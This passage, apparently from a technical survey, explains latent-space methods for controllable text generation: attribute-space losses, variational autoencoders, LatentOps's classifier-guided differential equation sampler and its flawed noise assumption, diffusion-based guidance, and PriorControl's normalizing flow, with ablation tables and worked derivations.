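I^t contains all the sentences of aspect t. The centre of the sentiment data is the average of positive and negative reviews, so it can move onto the centre of the news data while the two sentiments stay apart. However, a shared centre does not guarantee overlap, since a ring of points and a cluster in its middle have the same centre but no points in common.

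Computing the exact centres would mean re-encoding all 30,000 sentences after every update, so Gu and colleagues store one estimated centre per aspect. Each batch contains sentences from a single aspect. The program averages their vectors, adds up the distances from this average to the stored centres of the other aspects, and then replaces the stored centre of the batch's own aspect with the new average. The stored centres come from slightly older versions of the encoder, and they are also noisy. With 128 sentences per batch, the random error of a centre is about one eleventh of the spread of single sentences. Larger batches reduce this error but need more computing resources, which Gu and colleagues list as a limitation.

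The total loss is 0.5 L_R + 0.2 L_C + 0.3 L_G. Although the reconstruction loss, L_R, has the largest weight, Gu and colleagues prefer that it not converge too well. They only need to recover a sentence's attributes, so a report of a narrow defeat can be reconstructed as a differently worded report of one.

Later work on text autoencoders supports this choice. In *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026) reproduced up to 97.4 per cent of documents word for word in a test with texts of up to 1,024 tokens, but their latent representation contains about 300 times as many numbers as that of Gu and colleagues. They also describe a tension between fidelity, compression and smoothness. In a smooth space, small moves produce small changes in the text.

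Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, ran into a more extreme form of the problem. Their first autoencoder compressed four tokens into ten numbers and recovered more than 99.9 per cent of the tokens, but a slight change to those numbers could produce a completely unrelated sequence. Most control methods average or shift latent vectors, which would not work in such a space.

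### Training without one of the losses

Gu and colleagues retrained the system without the gap loss and without the classification loss, and ran the shared test on all three aspects:

| Version | Average relevance | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxic | Perplexity | Distinctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 87.4% | 86.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 28.4 | 49.5 |
| Without gap loss | 80.9% | 71.6% | 75.9% | 95.3% | 71.5 | 58.9 |
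| Without classification loss | 62.3% | 49.1% | 41.7% | 96.0% | 473.0 | 37.0 |

Without the gap loss, the system tends to express one attribute at the expense of the other. For positive sports texts, topic relevance was 94 per cent but sentiment relevance only 59 per cent, compared with 87 and 85 per cent for the full system. Perplexity more than doubled, which Gu and colleagues attribute to the program having to generate from sparser areas because the datasets are further apart. The rise in non-toxicity is less impressive than it looks, because most film reviews and news items are harmless anyway.

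Even the full system does not merge the datasets completely. Given the prompt "The last time" and the targets negative and sci/tech, it produced a complaint about a disappointing film seen in a theatre. The text is negative in the same way as the film reviews, and its only link to technology is a remark about a missing sound system.

Removing the classification loss destroyed the control. The sentiment score was 49.1 per cent because the classifier rated nearly all the texts negative whatever the target was. Relevance averaged 95 per cent for negative targets and about 3 per cent for positive ones. Among the topics, sci/tech reached 98 per cent while world and business stayed near 15 per cent. With a perplexity of 473, the texts were hardly readable, so these scores may only reflect the labels that the classifiers give to garbled text. Gu and colleagues explain that GPT-2 had to rebuild different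 sentences from nearly identical vectors, which made the training oscillate. The gap loss probably contributed, since an encoder can bring it to zero by mapping every sentence to the same point.

Removing either loss did less damage in two later systems that use the same pair. In MAGIC, a 2024 system by Liu and colleagues that also reuses the encoder and prefix design, average relevance fell from 92.6 to 85.9 per cent without the classification loss and to 88.6 per cent without the gap loss. MAGIC also has a loss that classifies the components of each latent vector, which presumably has some of the same effect. In *MacLaSa*, the share of texts with both the right sentiment and the right topic fell from 59.2 to 47.5 per cent without the classification loss and to 51.2 per cent without the gap loss. Ding and colleagues' claim that removing the classification loss makes the space "collapse completely"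 seems too strong, because perplexity stayed at 28 and random guessing among eight combinations would give only 12.5 per cent.

Both losses therefore helped in all three studies, and the classification loss mattered more. The size of the effect in the original system is less certain because Gu and colleagues report results from a single random seed, and their standard deviations measure variation across attribute combinations, not across repeated training runs.

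### The shape of an attribute

To visualize the clouds, Gu and colleagues projected them from 768 dimensions to two with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the points vary most. They then estimated the density of the points by placing a small Gaussian on each one and summing the Gaussians.

The world news distribution was clearly lopsided, with its densest area near the top of the plot, a long sparse tail running downwards, and a separate cluster in the lower right corner. Sports and sci/tech were also skewed, while positive and negative reviews looked roughly symmetric. In joint plots, the non-toxic comments overlapped widely with both sentiments. The overlaps between sentiments and topics were narrow and sparse, except for sci/tech. For sports, the midpoint between the centres of the topic and a sentiment lay outside the area where the two overlapped.

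The separate cluster makes the projected set of world-news vectors non-convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points can pass outside the set. The average of two world-news vectors can therefore land in a gap that contains no world news, which is a problem for any method that works by averaging.

A two-dimensional plot can establish such a defect but cannot rule it out. *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* bases this on the fact that PCA preserves convexity. If P is the projection, x and y are two points of a convex set S, and t lies between 0 and 1, then

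$$t\,Px+(1-t)\,Py=P\big(t\,x+(1-t)\,y\big)$$

Because S is convex, the point in brackets lies in S, so its projection lies in the projection of S. The projection is therefore convex too. If a projection is not convex, the original set is not convex either. But a non-convex set can have a convex projection, because projecting can close gaps in the point cloud.

The same reasoning applies to symmetry. A skewed projection implies that the original distribution is skewed, but a symmetric projection doesn't rule out skew in the other 766 dimensions. Gu and colleagues point out that PCA selects directions by variance, so it may miss a long tail that contains few points. Apparent overlap in a projection is also unreliable. Positive and negative reviews seem to intersect in a plot that includes two topics, but they separate when projected on their own, apart from some noise.

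The convexity argument also depends on the set having a definite boundary, but the plot shows 2,500 points, so somebody has to decide how empty a region must be to count as a gap. A small isolated cluster could also consist of unusual or mislabelled articles. The skewness seems more reliable because it rests on more points. Both plots show only how one encoder, trained with these three losses, arranged one sample of news, and not the shape of world news in general.

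Ding and colleagues plotted their own space with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. The attributes within each aspect were well separated, and the centres of sentiment and topic were close together, which is what the two losses are meant to achieve. Since t-SNE is not linear, the argument about convexity does not apply to its plots.

### Plain and variational autoencoders

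The encoder of Gu and colleagues maps a sentence to one point and is free to put that point anywhere. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, maps it to a small Gaussian cloud, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every dimension. The decoder receives a random draw z from this cloud, and the loss is

$$\mathcal L_E=-\mathbb E_{z\sim q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

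where q(z|x) is the cloud for sentence x. The first term is reconstruction again. The second measures how far the cloud is from a standard Gaussian, which is called the prior. In one dimension it equals

$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2\big)$$

The KL penalty is zero when a text's cloud of latent points has μ = 0 and σ = 1, and it grows if the cloud moves away from the origin or becomes very narrow. The clouds therefore crowd around the origin and overlap, leaving fewer gaps. According to *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), most language VAEs built on transformers use a Gaussian prior because it is easy to compute with and to optimize.

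Shao and colleagues made their brittle autoencoder more robust by turning it into a VAE. They also randomly dropped 15 per cent of the latent numbers and of the input tokens during training, and enlarged the latent vector from 10 to 128 numbers. The new decoder still recovered more than 99.9 per cent of the tokens when the vector contained noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The larger vector takes up more space, but the gain in robustness did not reduce accuracy. The experiment does not separate the effect of the VAE from that of the other changes.

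The second term can also ruin the training. It is smallest when every sentence has the same cloud, but then the latent vector contains no information about the sentence. GPT-2 can write a plausible sentence without that information, so training can drift into this state, known as KL vanishing. Ding and colleagues vary the weight of the term in cycles and apply a threshold to it, but they still describe the training as unstable and dependent on experience. Pathak and colleagues added a related penalty and another that kept their model close to the original language model. Of the two models they tested, exact reproduction fell from 53.6 to 29.8 per cent with one model and rose from 92.8 to 96.8 per cent with the other.

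The encoded sentences also aren't distributed like the prior. When Ding and colleagues started their sampler from random draws of the standard Gaussian, 37.8 per cent of the texts had both attributes, compared with 58.2 per cent when the starting points came from a small additional network trained to imitate the encoded sentences. The PriorControl paper separately objects that a VAE matches a sentence with a different random vector each time, whereas taking attribute distributions apart and recombining them requires an exact correspondence between sentences and vectors.

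Decoding points on the line between two encoded texts tests how smooth a latent space is. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) did this for 100 pairs of texts, with 101 points per pair. All the autoencoders it compared reproduced the two ends accurately, but they differed in the middle, far from any real text. In the smoothest space, the encoder was trained jointly with the model that generates the vectors, and the highest perplexity was about a third of that in an otherwise identical space where the two were trained separately. Good reconstruction of real sentences is therefore weak evidence about the points in between, where a method that combines attributes often has to sample. *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026) steers sentiment and toxicity in a latent space with a small classifier and reports a better balance of control and fluency than DExperts.

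Comparisons between the plain system of Gu and colleagues and *MacLaSa*, its closest variational counterpart, do not show which kind of autoencoder is better. In tests by Ding and colleagues, *MacLaSa* got both attributes right in 59 per cent of texts and the plain system in 50 per cent. The plain system had the lower perplexity, 12 against 28, but its texts were repetitive and tended to express every negative opinion with the word "bad". On balanced data, Liu and colleagues found almost equal average relevance, 88.2 per cent for *MacLaSa* and 87.4 per cent for the plain system. Differences in the results also cannot be attributed to the autoencoder alone, because *MacLaSa* has only 128 latent dimensions, trains its decoder and samples differently. LatentOps, the 2022 system of Liu and colleagues, also uses a VAE, built around a pretrained model with little adaptation.

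### Data requirements and conflicts

The plain system represents each attribute only as a cloud of points, so it needs many labelled sentences. It uses 2,500 to 5,000 per attribute, and Gu and colleagues expect it to do poorly with only a few. They consider this tolerable because each sentence needs a label for only one aspect, and such data are fairly plentiful. Liu and colleagues report the same weakness for MAGIC.

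The losses can also conflict. If the datasets differ greatly in content, the gap loss pulls together vectors that must stay apart for the decoder to rebuild the sentences. Gu and colleagues warn that the space may then have no reliable region where the attributes overlap. Some labelled datasets may therefore be impossible to combine this way, however large they are.

Even compatible datasets can contain misleading combinations of attributes. When Liu and colleagues used their mostly negative version of the news data, the plain system's topic relevance fell from 84.8 to 65.5 per cent, while its sentiment relevance rose from 86.7 to 91.2 per cent. The gap loss cannot correct this imbalance because it compares only the centres of whole datasets.

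Ding and colleagues note that adding a new aspect or attribute to a finished space requires retraining their entire VAE, because the existing encoder has not learned to separate it.

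## Guiding latent vectors with classifiers and differential equations

LatentOps (Liu et al., 2022) avoids this retraining by keeping attributes out of the autoencoder. It fits a variational autoencoder to unlabelled text, freezes it, and trains a small classifier for each aspect on the latent vectors. A new attribute needs only a new classifier, provided that the latent vectors already contain the relevant information. To generate a sentence, LatentOps uses a differential equation to move a random vector until the classifiers detect the desired attributes, then decodes the vector with GPT-2.

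### Fitting a latent space to GPT-2 large

The encoder, a small version of BERT, compresses each sentence into a latent vector of 64 numbers. The decoder is GPT-2 large with two additions: feedforward layers that feed it the latent vector, and a new transformer layer between its token embeddings and its original first layer. Training changes these additions and the table of token embeddings, which contains about 64 million numbers. The rest of GPT-2, which is most of the model, stays fixed. For the main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 443,000 sentences from Yelp reviews.

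Each classifier has four layers and about 3,700 parameters, and is trained on 200 labelled sentences per class. The sentiment labels came with the reviews, and a part-of-speech tagger supplied the tense labels. Yelp has no formality labels, so Liu and colleagues took labelled sentences from another dataset and encoded them with the Yelp autoencoder.

### Adding the energies

For a latent vector z and wanted attributes a₁, a₂ and so on, LatentOps defines the joint distribution

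$$p(z,a)=\mathcal N(z;0,I)\,\frac{e^{-E(a\mid z)}}{Z},\qquad E(a\mid z)=\sum_i\lambda_i E_i(a_i\mid z),\qquad E_i(a_i\mid z)=-\log p(a_i\mid z)$$

The Gaussian is the autoencoder's prior, Z is a normalizing constant, and the weights λᵢ set the relative importance of the attributes. If the classifiers give a vector a probability of 0.9 for positive sentiment and 0.5 for past tense, its energies are 0.11 and 0.69. With both weights at 1, the sum is 0.80, and e^(−0.80) is 0.45, the product of the two probabilities. Adding energies therefore multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that the attributes are independent given z.

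### Deriving the sampling equation

Nie, Vahdat and Anandkumar (2021), in *Controllable and Compositional Generation with Latent-Space Energy-Based Models*, developed the sampler for images, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to text. It comes from diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into data by reversing a process that gradually turns data into noise. At time t, the noisy version of a vector z₀ is

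$$z_t=\alpha_t z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t^2}\;\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

where αₜ falls from 1 at t = 0 to nearly 0 at t = T. An ordinary differential equation can run this process backwards without adding any randomness:

$$dz=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\big[z+\nabla_z\log p_t(z)+\nabla_z\log p_t(a\mid z)\big]\,dt$$

β(t) is the rate at which the forward process adds noise, pₜ is the distribution at noise level t, and time runs from T down to 0. A diffusion model normally needs a large network to estimate the middle term, but in this latent space the term is known. If z₀ follows a standard Gaussian, then zₜ does too, because its variance is αₜ² + (1 − αₜ²) = 1. The log-density of a standard Gaussian is −½‖z‖² plus a constant, so its gradient is −z, which cancels the z in front of it.

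If p(a|z) is also assumed to be the same at every noise level, only the classifiers remain:

$$dz=\tfrac12\beta(t)\,\nabla_z E(a\mid z)\,dt$$

Since time runs backwards, dt is negative and z moves against the gradient, towards lower energy. The factor β(t) affects only the speed. If s is the integral of ½β(t) over the sampling time so far, the equation becomes dz/ds = −∇E, which is plain gradient descent. Nie and colleagues lower β from 20 to 0.1 during sampling, over one unit of time, so the descent always lasts about 5 units of s. All the randomness comes from the starting point, and the prior does not influence the path.

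### The assumption about noise

Nie and colleagues state openly that the unchanging classifier is an assumption. They justify it by noting that the noisy vectors have the same distribution at every time, and Liu and colleagues present it as a consequence of that fact. But it doesn't follow. The vectors as a group keep the same distribution, while each one loses its connection to the sentence it came from, and so to that sentence's attributes. For a standard Gaussian prior, the correct probability is an average over the clean vectors that could have produced z:

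$$p_t(a\mid z)=\mathbb E_{\varepsilon}\Big[p\big(a\mid \alpha_t z+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t^2}\;\varepsilon\big)\Big]$$

When αₜ reaches 0, z drops out and the probability is the same everywhere, so its gradient is zero. A one-dimensional example shows how quickly this happens. Let the probability of positive be Φ(2z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. At z = 1, the schedule of Nie and colleagues gives:

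| Time t | Share of variance from the clean vector | Correct probability of positive | Probability under the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 52% | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The simplified equation covers three quarters of its descent between t = 1 and t = 0.5, when the correct classifier would be almost flat, so it pushes much harder than the exact equation. In the example, exact samples from p(z|a) have a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.70. The simplified equation moves a starting point of −1 to about 1.16 and a starting point of 1 to about 1.28. Nearly all the variation along the sentiment axis disappears, and every vector ends up where the classifier is confident. This gives high attribute relevance, but the vectors are no longer samples from the distribution that LatentOps defines.

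Diffusion can also run backwards with fresh noise at every step, and in theory this stochastic version yields the same distribution as the deterministic one. Assuming an unchanging classifier breaks this equivalence. The stochastic equation then has a drift of −½β(z + 2∇E), in which the prior still pulls z towards the origin, so the two versions should give different results. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, Nie and colleagues measured an accuracy of 97 per cent for the deterministic sampler and 75 per cent for the stochastic one. But the stochastic images were closer to real ones, with a distance score (FID, lower is better) of 2.99 against 6.63.

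Liu and colleagues found a similar gap when they controlled sentiment, tense and formality together. They also tried Langevin dynamics, the noisy gradient descent that COLD uses on text. Accuracy in the table is the geometric mean over the three attributes. Self-BLEU measures how much the generated texts overlap, so lower values mean more variety.

| Sampler | Accuracy | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Seconds for 150 texts |
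|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin dynamics | 0.573 | 2.3 | 96.8 | 5.1 |
| Stochastic equation | 0.675 | 62.5 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Deterministic equation | 0.937 | 25.8 | 21.1 | 5.5 |

The perplexity of 2.3 indicates failure, because Langevin dynamics kept producing variants of "awesome food is great as always!" Tuning may partly explain this. Nie and colleagues tried about a hundred settings of each sampler on images, and Langevin dynamics did as well as the deterministic equation when both used their best settings. The deterministic equation was much less sensitive to the settings and reached good results with as few as 42 steps on average, compared with 200. It is the better sampler in practice, even though its derivation is flawed.

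### Where the descent starts

In theory, the starting vector comes from the standard Gaussian prior. But real sentences do not fill the prior evenly, and Liu and colleagues found that Gaussian draws did not always decode into coherent text. They therefore trained a generative adversarial network, or GAN, on the encoded Yelp sentences. A GAN trains a generator to turn random noise into vectors that a second network cannot easily tell from real ones, in this case the encoded sentences. A generator with a single layer was enough.

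The starting vector matters a great deal because nothing in the equation later moves it back towards real sentences. *MacLaSa* uses the same equation and tests each part of the method. Only 13 per cent of texts generated directly from the GAN's vectors had the right sentiment and topic, about what chance would give with eight combinations. Following the equation from those vectors raised the share to 58 per cent. Starting from Gaussian vectors instead lowered that share and raised perplexity from 27 to 37.

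To edit a sentence, LatentOps starts from that sentence's latent vector, and a short descent keeps much of the content. For example, it edited "best korean food on this side of town" by changing only "best" to "worst". Liu and colleagues also generate 20 slightly different vectors around the end point and keep the one whose text best combines the target attribute with the original wording. This selection accounts for a good part of the success, as the share of edited Yelp sentences with the target sentiment was 75 per cent with two candidates and 95 per cent with 20.

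### Results on Yelp

In the main test, which used no such selection, Liu and colleagues generated 150 sentences for each combination of attributes and scored them with separately trained BERT classifiers. PPLM and FUDGE used the same 200 labelled sentences per class and ran on a GPT-2 large adapted to Yelp. A fully supervised GPT-2, fine-tuned for each combination, served as a reference.

| Method | Sentiment | Sentiment and tense | All three | Perplexity, all three | Self-BLEU, all three | Seconds for 150 texts |
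|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 0.86 | 0.677 | 0.598 | 17.5 | 30.5 | 3,182 |
| FUDGE | 0.77 | 0.565 | 0.556 | 11.5 | 35.9 | 36.1 |
| LatentOps | 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.937 | 25.8 | 21.1 | 5.5 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.98 | 0.969 | 0.919 | 10.3 | 36.8 | not reported |

LatentOps lost little accuracy as attributes were added, while PPLM's accuracy on formality was 0.56, where guessing would give about 0.5. LatentOps is faster because it searches once per sentence, in 64 dimensions, while PPLM and FUDGE do extra work at every token.

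The higher perplexity is less of a drawback than it seems. Human rewrites of Yelp sentences scored 24.5 on the same measure, and the measure favoured PPLM and FUDGE because their underlying model had the same architecture and training data as the scoring model. FUDGE also tended to produce very short, predictable sentences such as "great location." Still, some LatentOps sentences are odd in ways the classifiers don't detect, for example "they had me cold a lot!"

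Other parts of the comparison favour LatentOps. FUDGE's classifier has to classify unfinished sentences, which is hard to learn from 200 examples per class, so the test shows how the methods compare when labels are scarce. Liu and colleagues also report MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text matches the distribution of real text. For sentiment, LatentOps scored 0.81, PPLM 0.10 and FUDGE 0.05. But human rewrites scored only 0.055 in the paper's editing experiment, so a low MAUVE score here is weak evidence of bad text. All the tests used single sentences, and Liu and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to longer texts.

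### Attributes from different datasets

Attributes are also easy to combine on Yelp. Any review sentence has a sentiment, a tense and a degree of formality, so the autoencoder was trained on many examples of every combination. Positive sports news is harder to generate if the positive examples are film reviews and the sports examples are news items. *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space*, which introduces PriorControl, retrained LatentOps for the shared test of all three aspects. LatentOps averaged 82 per cent relevance, about the same as GeDi, with 83 per cent for sentiment but only 68 per cent for topic.

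*MacLaSa* addresses this problem by changing the latent space and keeping the sampler. Ding and colleagues train its autoencoder on film reviews and news together, with the classification and gap losses described earlier. They then freeze the space, train new classifiers on 10,000 labelled examples, and solve the same equation with hand-tuned weights for sentiment and topic. In their test, 59 per cent of *MacLaSa*'s texts had both attributes, compared with 44 per cent for LatentOps. Both systems took 0.1 seconds per text. Human raters gave *MacLaSa* 3.5 out of 5 for having the right attributes and LatentOps 2.2.

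The improvement was uneven. *MacLaSa* got 88 per cent of positive sports texts right but 38 per cent of negative ones, and 83 and 31 per cent for business. Averaged over the four topics, it succeeded on 77 per cent of positive targets and 43 per cent of negative ones. LatentOps had the same bias, at 56 and 33 per cent. Bringing the centres of the datasets together evidently did not create a large enough region of latent space for negative news, and a sampler guided only by classifiers cannot detect that such a region is missing.

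### Classifier guidance in other spaces

If a poorly organized space were the only problem, classifier guidance should work well in a better one. The PriorControl paper tests this directly, controlling one attribute at a time. It trains classifiers in the attribute space of Gu and colleagues, starts from randomly chosen training sentences with the desired attribute, and follows the LatentOps equation from there. It then does the same in the prior space, where a normalizing flow has given each attribute a Gaussian distribution.

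| Space | Guidance | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute space | none | 88.2% | 89.7% | 88.7% |
| Attribute space | classifier | 89.2% | 89.6% | 90.3% |
| Prior space | none | 88.9% | 81.4% | 91.8% |
| Prior space | classifier | 87.9% | 84.2% | 91.7% |

Classifier guidance improved results by at most 3 percentage points and sometimes made them slightly worse. In the attribute space, trying several random selections of starting sentences and keeping the best one for each attribute did better for sentiment, at 92.5 per cent. The differential equation did not cause the weak results, since sentiment relevance rose to 99.8 per cent when a Gaussian density replaced the classifier as the target in the prior space, though variety fell.

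The PriorControl paper attributes the weak results to the classifiers, which are poor models of probability density. A classifier can learn which class a vector more probably belongs to without learning whether any sentence lies nearby. Suppose the latent values z of positive and negative sentences follow Gaussians with means 1 and −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ideal classifier gives positive a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2z)), which is 0.88 at z = 1. At z = 10 it is almost exactly 1, although the density of positive sentences there is about 10¹⁸ times lower than at their centre. Descending the classifier's energy always increases z, whereas climbing the density of positive sentences moves z towards 1.

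The Gaussian prior in LatentOps's original formula would have limited such excursions. Because the prior cancels, only the fixed length of the descent and the flattening of the classifier's gradient keep the vector close to those of real sentences. The flattening may also explain why guidance added so little in the PriorControl test. The starting sentences already had the wanted attribute, so the classifiers were presumably confident about most of them and their gradients were close to zero.

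With several attributes, the descent can also stop in the wrong place. The same paper illustrates this with a drawing of two lopsided distributions that overlap away from the line between their centres. A search that starts inside the overlap can still drift to a saddle point, where the forces balance, outside both distributions. Because this is a drawing rather than an experiment, it shows that the failure is possible but not how often it happens.

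### Guidance within diffusion models

A real diffusion model does not need either of the shortcuts in LatentOps. STAR-LDM, the system in *Stop-Think-AutoRegress*, reads a prompt, pauses, plans the continuation in a latent space, and then generates it token by token. The plan is a sentence embedding of 768 numbers, of the kind that Sentence-T5, a pretrained encoder, would compute for the finished continuation. Since the continuation does not exist yet, STAR-LDM starts from pure noise and removes it in about 50 steps, taking the prompt into account at each one. To control an attribute y, a classifier adds its gradient at every step:

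$$\nabla_z\log p_t(z)+s\,\nabla_z\log p_t(y\mid z)$$

The scale s sets the strength of control, and setting it to 0 removes control entirely. The first term comes from a trained network and pulls the plan towards embeddings of real text, so it doesn't cancel. The classifier takes the noise level as an input and trains on embeddings with varying amounts of noise, so it can learn how little a very noisy vector reveals about sentiment. In the toy example above, it would learn the column of correct probabilities.

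The embedding mainly determines the content of the continuation. When the model received the embedding of a continuation about winning a pet fish at a carnival, the words whose probability rose most included "ring toss" and "gold fish". Attributes such as sentiment affect the choice of content throughout a text, so they are natural to control through the embedding.

These advantages require far more training than LatentOps needs. STAR-LDM starts from GPT-2 large and adds two transformer networks that translate between embeddings and the language model. All 956 million parameters, including the generator's, were trained on about 16 billion tokens of web text, although adding an attribute afterwards takes only a small classifier. The extra training also complicates the comparison with DExperts, since some of STAR-LDM's better balance of control and fluency may come from a stronger generator.

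Other diffusion models have no separate planning stage and refine all tokens in parallel. *Don't Let It Fade* (2025) identifies a different weakness of classifier guidance in these models, which it calls update forgetting. The classifier may push one position towards "delightful" at an early step, but later steps keep revising every position and can undo the change. The paper's remedy, token timestep allocation, gives each token its own noise level, so that tokens that matter for the attribute settle early while uncertain ones remain open to revision. The schedule can be fixed in advance or depend on the classifier's signal, and the diffusion model needs no further training. In sentiment control, the method raised accuracy by more than 20 per cent and nearly halved perplexity, with less than a fifth of the steps.

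## Mapping the attribute space to Gaussians with a normalizing flow

A classifier can rate a latent vector as almost certainly positive even though no sentence lies near it. PriorControl is meant to avoid this by estimating p(x|a), the density of vectors x in the attribute space given an attribute a, which is high only where sentences with that attribute are common. Its normalizing flow F maps the irregular attribute space to a prior space, where each attribute has a Gaussian distribution and the counterpart of x is z = F(x). Sampling a vector from a Gaussian and applying the inverse of F then gives a latent vector for GPT-2.

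### The change-of-variables rule

When an invertible function stretches a region, the same probability has to cover more room, so the density falls. When the function squeezes a region, the density rises. In one dimension, the slope of the function measures the stretching, and the density p of x follows from the density π of z:

$$p(x)=\pi(F(x))\left|\frac{dF}{dx}\right|$$

Suppose that x takes only positive values and that F(x) = ln x turns them into a standard Gaussian. The slope of the logarithm is 1/x, which gives:

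| x | z = ln x | Gaussian density at z | Slope 1/x | Density at x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | −1 | 0.24 | 2.72 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 2.72 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The Gaussian is symmetric, but the distribution of x is lopsided, with a peak at 0.37 and a long tail to the right. A simple density and a well-chosen function can thus describe a skewed cloud like the one for world news. However, the Gaussian's peak, z = 0, corresponds to x = 1, where the density of x is well below its maximum.

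In 768 dimensions, the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives, takes the place of the slope. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick et al., 2019) explains its absolute value as the factor by which a tiny volume around the point grows. The paper also notes that a chain of invertible functions is invertible and that its Jacobian determinant is the product of the separate determinants. A flow can therefore consist of many simple layers, as long as each is easy to invert and has a determinant that is quick to compute. Speed matters because an ordinary 768 × 768 determinant takes about 150 million multiplications, and training needs one for every vector at every step.

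### Coupling layers

*NICE* (2014) introduced a layer that meets both requirements. A coupling layer splits its input u into two parts, copies the first and changes the second by amounts that depend on the first. *NICE* mainly used a simple shift. *Lecture Notes on Normalizing Flows for Lattice Quantum Field Theories* (2025) gives the common affine form, which also rescales:

$$v_A=u_A,\qquad v_B=s(u_A)\,u_B+t(u_A)$$

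$$u_A=v_A,\qquad u_B=\frac{v_B-t(v_A)}{s(v_A)}$$

The functions s and t are neural networks, and they can be arbitrarily complex because inverting the flow doesn't require inverting them. The first part comes out unchanged, so feeding it to the same networks again gives the values needed to undo the scaling and the shift.

For example, let the input be (2, 3), and let the networks return s(2) = 1.5 and t(2) = −1. The output is (2, 3.5), since 1.5 × 3 − 1 = 3.5. To go back, the program reads the 2, computes the same 1.5 and −1, and gets (3.5 + 1)/1.5 = 3. The Jacobian is

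$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\ \partial v_B/\partial u_A&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The lower left entry contains the derivatives of both networks, but it doesn't affect the determinant because the upper right entry is zero. The determinant is therefore 1.5. For a 768-dimensional vector split in half, the log-determinant is the sum of 384 logarithms.

One layer leaves half the numbers unchanged, so the next layer swaps the roles of the two halves. According to *NICE*, it takes at least three layers for every number to be able to influence every other. Some later designs, including those in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows* (2024), also rotate the space between layers so that each layer splits it differently.

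### One Gaussian per attribute

Flows were not new to text when PriorControl appeared. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) mapped BERT's sentence vectors to a single standard Gaussian, and *Fine-grained Sentiment Controlled Text Generation* (2020) put a flow on a sentence vector to control sentiment. *StyleFlow* (2022) used one to rewrite sentences in another style while keeping their content. *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space*, the PriorControl paper, fits one shared flow under which every attribute gets a Gaussian of its own:

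$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{(x,a)}\Big[\log\pi(F(x)\mid a)+\log\Big|\det\frac{dF}{dx}\Big|\Big],\qquad \pi(z\mid a)=\mathcal N(\mu_a,\sigma_a^2)$$

The sum runs over all labelled sentence vectors. Each attribute has a centre μₐ of 768 numbers and a spread σₐ of another 768. The covariance is diagonal, meaning that the dimensions vary independently within an attribute. Written out, the loss for one sentence is, apart from a constant,

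$$\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{768}\Big(\frac{z_j-\mu_{a,j}}{\sigma_{a,j}}\Big)^2+\sum_{j=1}^{768}\log\sigma_{a,j}-\log\Big|\det\frac{dF}{dx}\Big|$$

The first term pulls each sentence towards the centre of its attribute, and the last keeps the flow from mapping every sentence to the same point. If a well-fitted flow scaled the whole space, including the centres, down by half while the spreads stayed the same, the first term would fall by about 288. The last term would rise by 768 × ln 2, or about 532, so the loss would increase.

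Each sentence is labeled for only one aspect, so these data can't be used to estimate how common each attribute is or which attributes occur together. The sum therefore uses p(x|a) rather than the density of all sentences together, and the objective requires neither estimate. The flow only has to place the reviews, news items and comments in one space, where their overlaps can be studied.

The flow has eight layers, each with two linear layers and one activation layer, and keeps all 768 dimensions. Training took nine hours and ran for 300,000 steps with 100 vectors each, so it used each of the 30,000 sentences about a thousand times on average.

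### From a Gaussian to a text

Suppose the order is a text about sport that begins with "The lake". The program draws 768 random numbers ε from a Gaussian with standard deviation λ, scales them by the spread of the sports attribute and adds its centre:

$$z=\mu_{\text{sports}}+\sigma_{\text{sports}}\,\varepsilon$$

It then runs the eight layers backwards to get a vector x in the attribute space. The prefix network and GPT-2 use x to continue "The lake" as before. Generation uses no classifier and runs the flow only once per text. Setting λ to 1 samples the fitted Gaussian unchanged, but the main experiments on single attributes use 0.6, which strengthens control but somewhat reduces variety.

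### The three properties

The PriorControl paper proves three properties that are supposed to guarantee that control in the prior space carries over to the attribute space.

The paper's "attribute preservation" result is correct but uninformative. The paper defines a point as having an attribute if the attribute's density there is greater than zero, and it shows that the flow preserves this. But a Gaussian's density is greater than zero everywhere, so every point in the prior space counts as positive, negative, toxic, non-toxic and about all four topics at once. More usefully, the change-of-variables rule implies that a region and its counterpart in the other space contain the same share of the probability. If 95 per cent of the fitted sports density lies inside some region of the prior space, then 95 per cent lies inside the corresponding region of the attribute space. Sampling from the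 Gaussian and inverting the flow therefore samples exactly from the fitted p(x|a).

"Inequality maintenance" has real content. At any given point, both attributes have the same determinant, so

$$p(x\mid a_1)-p(x\mid a_2)=\big[\pi(z\mid a_1)-\pi(z\mid a_2)\big]\Big|\det\frac{dF}{dx}\Big|$$

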